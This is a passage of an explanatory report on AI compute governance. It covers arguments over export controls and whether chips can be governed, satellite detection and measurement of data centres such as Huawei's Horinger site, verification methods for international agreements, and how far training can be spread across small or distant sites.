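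Barnett thinks governments' refusal to accept inspection could be reversed. He cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. AI chips, however, are harder to isolate than missiles because companies and armed forces use the same kinds for many purposes. If a serious incident persuaded governments to accept inspection within a year, they would benefit greatly from having already developed the technology for it. If they never accepted it, they could still use much of that technology to enforce rules on companies at home.

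## The view that compute is a poor means of control

Sastry et al. and Barnett agree that compute is governable today but disagree about how long it will stay so. Other writers think compute gives governments little useful control over AI, or that governments lose this control by using it. Some oppose any attempt to govern AI through compute. Others object only to American export controls on chips, and their arguments don't always apply to registries, reporting rules or inspections.

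### Whether AI can be separated from other computing

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024) that "AI" is a misleading label for new uses of computing. In his account, these uses grew out of a worldwide system of devices, networks, data and software, and can't be clearly separated from the system's other uses. Governing AI would therefore require control of chips, cloud services, data, software and the internet, and no state has authority over all of these. Mueller concludes that proposals to govern AI tend either to be unworkable or to centralise power to an extraordinary degree, harming free expression and competition.

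Mueller denies that a regulator can tell AI compute apart from other compute, though he could accept that chips are physical, countable and made by few firms. If he is right, a government would have to detect and count computers in general to detect and count AI compute. His research group, the Internet Governance Project, writes that a working pause on AI would involve "systematic surveillance and control of ICT capabilities worldwide" (ICT is information and communications technology).

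The group also notes that the US government classified encryption as a weapon in the 1970s and spent decades trying to keep strong encryption from civilians. Sastry and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the same history, because people can copy an encryption method but not a chip.

In *The US Is Fighting for Control of AI*, Pyzyk (2026) compares AI with the internet's address system, which the United States once oversaw, and finds that AI has no such central point of control yet. The hardware comes fairly close to having one. Data-centre AI chips are a separate class of product. They cost tens of thousands of dollars each and go into servers that few homes or offices could power. They are a tiny fraction of all chips, and five American companies own most of the world's AI compute. A regulator can count H100s without deciding which software qualifies as AI. That count would include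 some chips used for scientific work, but it would exclude phones, laptops and nearly everything else that worries Mueller.

This approach also limits which states can govern compute, since a government that hosts no large clusters has little to inspect. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins) describes the possibilities as uneven around the world, because the approach relies on states that have AI compute within their territory.

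The technical distinction between AI chips and consumer chips is also less clear than the commercial one. American export rules score a chip by multiplying its operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number it processes. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) calculates a score of about 5,285 for Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers. That is roughly a third of an H100's score, and high enough that the rules of October 2023 restricted the card's export to China. Nvidia then made a compliant version for China. Gaming cards have less memory than data-centre chips. They also exchange data more slowly, partly because Nvidia blocks direct communication between them in software. In 2024 a start-up published modified software that removed the block.

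The reply to Mueller therefore depends on the size of the training run. If RTX 4090s could achieve 40% of their peak speed, as in the earlier examples, a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 97,000 cards. A 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft treaty, would take about 1,000. Cards in separate homes, linked by ordinary internet connections, would achieve much less than 40%. But if consumer cards became ten times as fast and networks became good enough to keep them busy, 100 cards could complete the smaller run. To prevent that, a regulator would have to watch the consumer market, as Mueller predicts.

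Better networks support Mueller's argument only in some cases. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes training spread across several clusters from training on hardware contributed by volunteers. A developer who links five data centres still has to fill them with AI chips, so only volunteer training on ordinary computers would erase the distinction between AI chips and other computers, which Mueller denies. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines the possibility that developers might also divide AI chips into groups too small to require registration. That would make the chips harder to find, but they would still be a distinct product whose makers could report every sale.

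Mueller's objection is much stronger against controls on how people use models, because supervising every small set of chips that can run a model would take the broad powers he warns about. It is currently weak against rules that cover only frontier training, but it will become stronger if consumer hardware becomes powerful enough for dangerous training runs.

### Whether better software makes up for worse chips

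American export rules assume that a country without the fastest chips can't make the most capable AI. Gupta, Walker and Reddie, who work at the University of California, Berkeley, reject this assumption. Gupta and colleagues argue from three premises:

- Chinese firms still obtain restricted chips by stockpiling them before a ban, buying them illegally or renting them through cloud companies.
- Better software lets these firms train leading models on slower chips that they can buy legally.
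- Whenever the United States lowers the performance limit, chipmakers have a strong financial reason to design a new chip just below it.

They conclude that further restrictions on hardware won't be enough to hold back Chinese AI. They mainly dispute the property of quantifiability. They accept that officials can measure a chip's speed, but deny that this speed determines what its owner can build. The computer scientist Sara Hooker raises a related objection to legal thresholds for training compute.

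Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight language model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. It matched or beat other leading open models on several tests, and Tencent says in its documentation that it trained the model on H20s, which the export rules then allowed. The model has a mixture-of-experts design that uses 52 billion parameters for each token, so it needs about an eighth as much compute per token as Llama 3.1 405B. Tencent also used 16-bit numbers and split the model across many chips in a way that kept the chips busy. The H20 has more memory than the standard H100 (96 gigabytes versus 80), which makes large models easier to split.

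Gupta and colleagues put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, but its peak speed is only about 15% of the H100's. If Tencent had used as many training tokens as Meta did for Llama 3.1, its run would have taken about 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP. On the earlier assumptions, that would require about 1,600 H100s or 10,000 H20s running for 90 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would require 32,000 H100s or about 215,000 H20s over the same period. A rich company can afford the extra chips much more easily for a run of Tencent's size than for one at the frontier.

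Hunyuan-Large is therefore good evidence against limiting the speed of each chip, but much weaker evidence against controlling the total amount of compute. Tencent didn't have to evade the rules to use H20s, so its success doesn't show what would happen if the United States restricted H20s too. Gupta and colleagues expect that such a ban would cost American companies a great deal and still leave China with stockpiles and its own chips. As evidence that restricted chips were used, they cite projects linked to Tencent that mention A100s and, in one case, eight H100s. Eight chips show that some were available, but a frontier run needs thousands of times as many.

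The software methods are also available to everyone. Gupta and colleagues themselves call the 16-bit format a de facto standard and note that American university labs rely on similar techniques because they too lack the best chips. Better software may therefore defeat a policy meant to keep a particular capability from China, but a policy meant only to preserve an American lead could still work.

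*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* supports a narrower version of the criticism. It explains that export controls assume officials can check who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through other countries, and stop a barred buyer from renting chips or combining many slower ones. The controls don't give officials any of these abilities. That could be a reason to expand compute governance by adding inspections and reporting.

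Critics disagree about what should replace the present controls. Gupta and colleagues want the US government to identify the uses of AI that most threaten public safety, then train its own models on limited hardware to estimate what China can do. This would give the government better information but wouldn't prevent anything. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) proposes combining compute thresholds with limits on the use of models and checks on who accesses them through the cloud, because an adversary would find it harder to get around all three. It adds that gaps between national rules would undermine the scheme unless allies adopted it too.

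### Whether exclusion creates competitors

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has repeatedly criticised the export controls. In May 2025 he called them "a failure" and said they had fuelled a surging Chinese chip industry (Axios, 2025). He put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 50%, down from 95% four years earlier. By October he put it at zero (Fortune, 2025). In a later interview he allowed that the policy might have made sense at first but said it had "already largely backfired" (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*).

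Huang argues that Chinese developers who can't buy Nvidia's AI chips will buy them from Chinese firms instead. Those firms can then spend the money on designing better chips, while Nvidia loses revenue it could have spent on research. Huang also says that about half the world's AI researchers are in China, and that the United States benefits when they build on American technology. He concludes that the controls weaken the American lead they are meant to protect. In terms of the four properties, he denies that excludability will last, because buyers who are shut out will help to end the concentration of supply.

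Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in this conclusion, since it would earn money from sales to China whether or not they served American security. *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025) reports that the company wrote down its inventory by $5.5 billion after the government began requiring licences for such sales. Companies also lobby for controls. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips, is a driving force behind the MATCH Act, a bill to tighten controls on chipmaking.

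Writers outside Nvidia make much the same argument. *The End of Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that controls on industrial goods often prompt other countries to develop replacements, and gives Huawei's use of Chinese-made 5G chips in its phones as an example. The Internet Governance Project agrees with Huang, while acknowledging that he has an interest in the outcome. It cites estimates by Federal Reserve economists that export controls since 2010 have reduced the market value of affected American companies by $158 billion and that of the targeted Chinese companies by $18 billion. These figures cover more than AI chips, and changes in market value don't measure how much either country's AI developers gained or lost.

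Market share has the same limitation. A fall to zero shows that Nvidia lost its legal sales, but Chinese developers are better off only if other suppliers fully replace what they can no longer buy. China was also trying to build its own chip industry before October 2022, so the controls can't be the only cause of Huawei's progress. Huang's argument depends on how much sooner China will have competitive chips because of the controls, and how much less compute it will have until then.

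Continued sales would not clearly preserve American control either. They would keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia, but would also give them more compute immediately. The United States could use that dependence to restrain them only by threatening to cut off supplies, and a credible threat would give China the same reason to build its own chips. Huang's case is stronger as an argument about revenue and technical leadership than about controlling AI.

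The Internet Governance Project also doubts that delaying China would achieve much. It follows the political scientist Jeffrey Ding in arguing that countries gain wealth and power mainly by using a technology throughout their economies, and it doubts that a lead of six or nine months in chips would decide a war. This is a serious objection to controls meant to secure a national advantage, but it matters less to someone like Barnett, who wants to stop every country from training a dangerous model.

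Huang and Barnett agree that governments could lose their present ability to exclude buyers. Gupta and colleagues doubt that this ability is worth much even now. If they are right that software can largely make up for missing chips, Chinese firms have less need for the domestic chip industry that Huang says the controls are creating.

### The questions in dispute

Supporters of compute governance, those who expect it to weaken and those who reject it give different answers to these questions:

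- Can a developer hide a large training site?
- Can a developer spread a frontier training run over many small sites?
- Can governments keep chips from particular buyers?
- Do counts of chips and operations measure what matters about an AI system?
- Will a few firms continue to make nearly all AI chips?
- Does the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres give governments enough warning?
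- Do older chips become unimportant before governments lose track of them?
- Will dangerous capabilities continue to need large amounts of compute?

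## Can a large training site be hidden?

A developer could hide a training site itself, or only what its chips are doing. Researchers outside government now find and measure many of the largest sites using satellite images and public records. They are less likely to find a site just big enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and they can't tell from the images what any site is computing.

### What a large site shows

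The first visible sign of a large data centre is usually construction, starting with a large area of cleared land. Roofs and outdoor equipment follow over months or years. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph these stages often, and the images are free but too coarse to show machinery. Sharper images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. That is cheap for checking a suspected site, but a single set of images covering China would cost about $144 million even at the $15 rate.

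From above, a finished data hall can look much like a warehouse, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish it. Cooling equipment, usually rows of boxes with fans on top, stands around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, mostly diesel, appear as rows of plain rectangles beside the walls. A substation nearby, with cables running from it, connects the site to the electricity grid. These features vary by country. For example, Chinese operators often put a building over the substation.

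Cooling is especially informative because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the operator has to remove. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, an Epoch AI researcher says the group concentrates on cooling because it is such a useful clue to power consumption. Cooling can also help show whether a site is running, since observers can see fans turning and water vapour condensing above cooling towers, and thermal cameras on drones can pick up heat.

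Large sites also generate paperwork. American companies normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. Builders and equipment suppliers sometimes publicise their part in a project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centres contain many specialised components besides AI chips, so suppliers' private records could also help reveal a hidden site. But documents can be wrong or out of date. The Federation of American Scientists compared images of data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis with official accounts, and found that announced timelines and permits didn't always match activity at the sites.

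### From chips to megawatts

The 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example needs about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. Their servers draw about 41 megawatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI adds 14% for the site's other computing equipment, which brings the total for computing equipment to about 46.5 megawatts, or 1.45 kilowatts per chip. To include cooling and other overheads at peak demand, Epoch AI multiplies that total by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. The whole site would therefore need 56 to 65 megawatts.

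The common rule of thumb of 1.4 kilowatts per H100 puts the site's power draw at 45 megawatts, which is about right for the computing equipment but leaves out the cooling. At Epoch AI's estimated capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the site would cost about $1.8 billion.

More efficient chips would make the same run easier to hide. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the Memphis site of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), has 1.112 million H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts of IT power. That is 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so the example run would need only about 27 megawatts on such hardware.

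### How Epoch AI measures a site

Epoch AI first has to learn that a site exists. It follows news, company announcements, social media and other databases, and sometimes finds one data centre while studying another. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched images of the county for cleared land. They found several likely buildings and recognised the design from an Amazon site in Indiana.

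The next step is to identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure their fans. Epoch AI has a statistical model, based on specifications for hundreds of cooling products, that converts these features into an estimate of how much heat each unit can remove. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The division is necessary because power supplies and lighting also give off heat. At one Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which implies a capacity of about 212 megawatts. If the overhead is between 1 and 1.2, the building's IT power is between 175 and 210 megawatts.

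To convert power into computing capacity, researchers still need to know which chips the site contains. If the company hasn't disclosed them, Epoch AI infers the type from its estimates of which chips the owner had, allowing three months between sale and installation. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, it would assume a mixture of two generations of TPU. It estimates the number of chips by dividing IT power by the power needed per chip, including a share of the surrounding equipment, and then converts the result into H100-equivalents. A wrong guess about the chips can therefore make the compute estimate wrong even if the power estimate is right.

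According to product specifications, real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts. Epoch AI's estimates have come closer, falling between 77% and 118% of other reference values, and its analysis suggests that 80% of IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. But Epoch AI adjusted the model using some of the same reference values, so it is probably less accurate on unfamiliar equipment than these figures suggest. When researchers misidentified the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size.

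Comparing several independent sources can reveal such mistakes. Epoch AI had six estimates of total power for each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147.

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking compute, because the number of chips, their type and their power consumption were all hard to determine from the images. Epoch AI's results largely resolve the difficulty with power consumption at sites with visible cooling. The difficulty with chips remains, since Epoch AI has to get their type from other evidence.

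### Horinger as a test

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is harder to track than an American site because Chinese sites usually have fewer public records. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* traces the project from October 2023, when contractors began clearing three areas of land. Only two of the areas later had enough cooling for AI hardware. By August 2026, Epoch AI judged that three buildings were operating.

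| Date | Building that had opened | Signs of operation | IT power of the whole site | Compute of the whole site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 | Complete structure, moving fans | 42 MW | 19,000 H100-equivalents |
| May 2026 | Building 4 | Complete structure, moving fans, parked cars | 87 MW | 41,000 H100-equivalents |
| August 2026 | Building 5 | Complete structure, moving fans | 170 MW | 81,000 H100-equivalents |

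Moving fans leave coloured smears in the images because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. In March 2026 Epoch AI did not yet count Building 4 as fully operational, because it saw no vapour above the cooling towers and a crane was still over the building.

If the usual error applies, the site's true IT power is probably about 120 to 240 megawatts. With 81,000 H100-equivalents, Horinger could complete the 10^26 FLOP run in about 36 days, on the earlier assumptions. Matching Grok 4, the largest known run, would take about six months. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Horinger's computing capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's. Comparing IT power understates this gap, because Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, draws more power than Colossus 2 (1,037 megawatts) but has less compute.

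Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent, roughly two and a half times as much as Colossus 2. At that ratio, the example run would take about 67 megawatts. A country that depends on less efficient chips must therefore build bigger and more visible sites for the same training run.

The case is good evidence that outsiders can measure a known site in China, but Huawei made little attempt to hide this one. Officials held a ceremony when work began, the local government announced that Building 2 had passed a completion step, and Epoch AI used a published figure for how full the area's server racks were. Epoch AI had less information about a larger site elsewhere in Inner Mongolia. Its *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 123,000 H100-equivalents and 221 megawatts there from images, its cooling model and information about chips, without the permits that help it assess sites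 in the United States.

### The sites that searchers may miss

Epoch AI warns that it may overlook smaller data centres, especially those under 100 megawatts, and the site for the example run would draw only 45. Sites this small can be measured, since Epoch AI covers some under 50 megawatts and Horinger's first building drew only 42, but they are hard to notice among thousands of other industrial buildings.

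In November 2026 Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 45% of the world's AI compute (90% interval 30% to 78%), up from 15% a year earlier. Most of the rest need not be secret, because Epoch AI gives priority to large sites, has covered the United States more thoroughly than other countries, and mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. Epoch AI is also a small research group, and a government could search more systematically.

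*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, which it equates with 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them. A site of this size has unusually large cooling equipment for a building of its dimensions. At 1,000 H100-equivalents the cooling looks more like that of other commercial buildings, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container with no noticeable cooling outside.

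An agency looking for smaller sites also has more places to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. An agency could investigate a thousand sites individually but would struggle to investigate thirty thousand.

Their 10-megawatt figure would make the site for the example run easily detectable. However, the figure rests on a single open-source analysis, and they think that even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a range that includes the 32,000 needed for the example run, might escape detection if their operators tried to hide them. They consider a 100,000-chip site difficult to conceal, but say that what is possible remains very uncertain.

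Some ordinary data centres are already hard to assess from the outside. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external cooling fans, yet each can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as operators pack more power into each building.

A blind trial would give a better estimate of how many sites searchers miss. Data-centre companies could give a referee the locations of all their AI sites in a region, and a team without the list could search for them using images and public records. The share found at each size would show how well the methods work on sites that nobody is hiding. The same team could find at most that share of concealed sites.

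### What governments can add

Governments have sources that independent researchers lack, but many of these sources depend on cooperation. Any state with satellites can photograph a rival's territory. Koopmanschap and Barten note that aircraft need access to the airspace, and electricity records require help from the utilities. A government investigating a domestic company can usually get both. When it suspects another state, it may have to rely on satellites and intelligence unless an agreement gives it more access.

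Electricity records would be most useful for finding large sites. A continuous load of 45 megawatts stands out, but a site drawing 100 kilowatts would be one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers. Customs records show how many chips enter a country, but not which building they end up in.

Inspectors can follow up on these clues. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes combining satellite and aerial images, including infrared, with visits to suspect sites. It also suggests checking declared data centres for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips. But according to the paper, inspections would struggle against a well-hidden site with strong security.

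Whistleblowers may expose a training site that images don't reveal. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends secure, anonymous channels for reporting secret AI projects. It notes that AI research needs relatively few chips, so whistleblowers may matter more when the secret is a research programme than when it is a large site. But a large site has more potential whistleblowers, since construction workers, suppliers and operating staff may all know something about it.

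*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends relying mainly on tracking chips through the supply chain, because secret data centres may be difficult to find. If chips were missing from sales records, governments could start looking for a hidden site. Koopmanschap and Barten use the same idea to estimate the maximum size of a hidden cluster. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to named companies. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. This limit is weak because a million H100-equivalents would be enough to run about thirty copies of the example run at once.

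### How long a secret project could last

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic in Plan A, its proposal for a verified agreement between the United States and China. *Introducing Plan A* says the group expects investigators to locate 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide easily, and the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would help locate the rest. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the same plan, say about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare.

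If these figures are right, a secret project would have far less compute than its open rivals. But the missing 1.5% would still be about 300,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice what the largest known training run would need if spread over 90 days. The estimate assumes that both governments cooperate and audit the chip companies, and it doesn't cover how long the missing compute would stay hidden.

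Secret nuclear programmes offer a possible comparison. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) counts four that came to light after 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea, and assumes a detection probability of about 90%, in line with assessments by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Neither figure shows how long discovery takes, and the count excludes any programmes that are still secret. Unlike nuclear material, AI chips leave no radioactive traces for inspectors to find.

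Observers could find a secret training site during construction as well as during training. Horinger's first building took about 20 months from land clearing to operation. If a secret site took as long and then ran for 90 days, observers would have 23 months to find it. They would need about a 70% chance of finding it each year to have a 90% chance over the whole period. If they began looking only when training started, they would need a 90% chance of finding it within three months. The public does not know how often agencies could do either, and a blind trial of open sources would answer only part of that question.

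### From the building to the training run

Finding a building doesn't establish who owns or uses the chips inside. Epoch AI says only that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, possibly owns and uses those at the VNET site. In *Google Omaha*, Epoch AI is confident that Google owns the hardware but marks Google DeepMind as a "speculative" user. Cloud companies often keep their arrangements with AI developers secret. Data-centre landlords rarely disclose their other tenants, according to Lawfare. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of customers who train AI models on their servers, but in Lawfare's account the government then lost interest.

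Learning what the customer is doing is even harder. TechNode (2026), citing a Bloomberg story, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at another site in Inner Mongolia and use them for inference, with no current plans for training. That information came from people familiar with the plans. If DeepSeek later used the chips for training, the building and its cooling equipment could look the same from above.

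Measuring a site's electricity use more closely may not help much. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says it is difficult to tell training from other work by power consumption alone when a well-resourced state is trying to deceive the inspectors. It proposes several methods that require access to the site.

One method is to account for the chips' time. The operator would keep a record of every job, and inspectors would repeat a sample of the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. If the results matched, the operator could show that too little time was left over for a banned training run. The example run takes about 69 million chip-hours. Horinger supplies about 710 million H100-equivalent hours a year, so inspectors would have to account for at least 90% of them to rule out such a run. Larger sites are easier to find, but a smaller unexplained share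 of their time is enough for a whole run, so at Colossus 2 inspectors would have to account for more than 99%.

Another method is to restrict the connections between groups of chips, since text inference needs far less data to pass between groups than training does. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections but only a slow link to the outside. It could still serve users but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors could check these connections without seeing the developer's code. The method would be less effective if developers found ways to train with less communication, which would also let them spread training across many small sites.

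*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that checking known data centres could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort to install specialised verification hardware and build a data centre that all parties had verified. Rodriguez and Cox give Plan A's cost as under $10 billion for the initial hardware, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% on the cost of each new data centre. But these checks work only at sites that inspectors can enter. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as dangerous training runs need less compute, finding undeclared sites will become unworkable before monitoring declared ones does.

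## Can training be spread over many small sites?

Instead of putting 32,000 chips in one place, a developer could try to divide them among many small sites, which a search for large sites would miss. Companies with giant data centres already do a version of this by linking a few of them, but each one is still easy to see. A government would have much more trouble finding hundreds of small sites that worked together over the ordinary internet.

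### Why training usually happens in one place

During training, each chip processes part of a batch of data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The chips then combine their results, update the model and start on the next batch. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, they do this several times a second. A chip that finishes early has to wait, because every copy of the model must be identical before the next batch begins.

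Training a large model requires very fast connections between chips. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put the speed at hundreds of gigabytes a second between chips in the same server and tens of gigabytes a second between servers in a data centre. Internet connections carry about a thousand times less than the links between servers, and each message takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds instead of a few millionths of a second. Breakdowns are another reason to keep the chips at one site. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. Staff at a single site can bring in spare machines and restart from a saved copy, which is much harder with machines that belong to strangers.

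Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long training would take if a developer used the standard method over home internet connections. DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, took about 235,000 updates to train. At a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second, exchanging each update would take about eight days, so the whole run would last around 5,000 years.

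### Training separate copies

DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids most of this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data for a set number of steps without contacting the others. The sites then calculate how each copy has changed from the shared starting version, average those changes, and update the shared version with the average. Every site starts the next round from the updated version.

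In the original experiments, the copies could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance. That would cut the 5,000 years in Epoch AI's example to about ten. Developers also make each exchange smaller by storing the changes in fewer bits, or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for a later round. A newer version of DiLoCo exchanges one part of the model at a time, so the chips can keep working during the exchange.

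Copies of a model trained on different data diverge, and averaging two good copies may produce a worse model. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* describes two copies moving down parallel valleys, where lower ground means fewer errors. The point halfway between them may be on the hill that separates the valleys.

Training becomes less efficient as the number of copies grows. Epoch AI reports that going from one copy to eight hurts the result as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the same relationship held for 10,000 copies, the developer would need about six times as much compute as at a single site. The 10^26 FLOP run described earlier would then take about 190,000 H100s instead of 32,000. Larger models seem to lose less efficiency, but the experiments used to estimate the effect had at most 16 copies and used models with at most 16 billion parameters.

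### What developers have trained this way

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe their training run as the largest of this kind. They trained a model with 72.7 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging model updates that the software had compressed by a factor of 146. The chips were therefore computing about 94.5% of the time, compared with 82% for INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model from Prime Intellect. At least 70 participants joined at some point, and an average of about 17 contributed to each exchange.

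Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Meta's Llama 2 70B, trained on nearly twice as much data, scored 65.6%, but did better on several other tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in their data and training recipes, so the comparison isn't fully controlled. Matching Llama 2, which came out in 2023, is good evidence that the method works at this size, but the best models of 2026 are far more capable.

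The organisers expected each participant to supply at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, or about 18 H100-equivalents, so the participants weren't ordinary home users. MIRI's draft treaty would allow only 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, so every participant would have had to register.

Pluralis-8B, from July 2026, ran mostly on consumer GPUs. Avraham and colleagues divided the model so that each machine held only some of its layers and passed its results to another machine. This lets people take part with hardware that couldn't hold the whole model. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines took part, joining 669 times and leaving 607 times. Per unit of computing power, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a single H100 cluster would have. But the model was small, with 8.6 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, and it used about a nineteenth as much compute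 as Covenant-72B.

| Model | How its developers trained it | Training compute (FLOP) | Grok 4's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | Over the internet | 2.6 × 10^22 | 19,000 |
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 6 × 10^22 | 8,000 |
| Consilience 40B | Over the internet | 2.9 × 10^23 | 1,700 |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1,000 |
| GPT-4 | In large data centres | 2.1 × 10^25 | 24 |
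| Llama 3.1 405B | In large data centres | 3.8 × 10^25 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | In large data centres | 6.6 × 10^25 | 8 |
| Grok 4 | In large data centres | 5 × 10^26 | 1 |

The figures for Pluralis-8B and Nous Research's Consilience model come from multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. Those for GPT-4, GPT-5 and Grok 4 are Epoch AI's estimates.

0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, disputes Covenant-72B's record. It says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model with China Mobile in July 2025 over ordinary one-gigabit connections. A model's parameter count doesn't determine how much compute its training used. When the company made this claim in a press release, it had only just begun a public retraining whose results outsiders could check.

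Even Covenant-72B was small enough to train in one room. On the earlier assumptions, about 155 H100s could do the same work in 90 days, and the computing equipment would draw only about 225 kilowatts. Satellite searchers would probably miss such a site, so spreading the run over the internet made it almost no harder for them to find. Distribution starts to matter for satellite searches when a single site would need 10 megawatts or more, which means a run roughly 50 times larger than Covenant-72B.

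### Linking a few giant sites

Large companies have a different reason to divide their training runs: few places can supply several gigawatts of electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and that Nvidia tested training between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Google has since introduced Virgo, a network meant to make a whole campus work as one system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*. Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment to link sites in different regions.

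Epoch AI sketches a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times as large as Grok 4's, at 23 sites in the eastern United States with a combined power draw of 10 gigawatts. The company training the model would connect the sites with 4,800 kilometres of its own optical fibre. Each batch would take about five seconds to process, and the sites could then combine their results in under a quarter of a second, which would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

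Because these sites would exchange results after every batch, their copies of the model would stay identical, and the company would avoid the main drawback of DiLoCo. But the project would be hard to hide, because the smallest of the 23 sites would draw 300 megawatts, several times as much as the site for the 10^26 FLOP example, and laying the fibre would require permits in many states. Epoch AI expects companies to build single campuses where they can, since those are simpler to run, and to link distant campuses mainly for clusters above 10 gigawatts.

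Governments could therefore still find these sites, but inspectors would have to consider them together. At Horinger alone, they would need to account for about 90% of the chips' time to rule out the example run. An operator that linked ten sites of that size could complete the run with about 1% of the time at each, so inspectors would need to account for more than 99% of the time at every site.

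### How far internet training could grow

Training over the internet uses far less compute than frontier training, but it has grown quickly. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute of the largest internet runs had increased about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up around the middle of 2031. The runs of 2026 have not kept up that pace. Covenant-72B is within the range Epoch AI gave for the largest earlier runs, and Pluralis-8B is below it. But new records come irregularly, so a few months are weak evidence about the trend.

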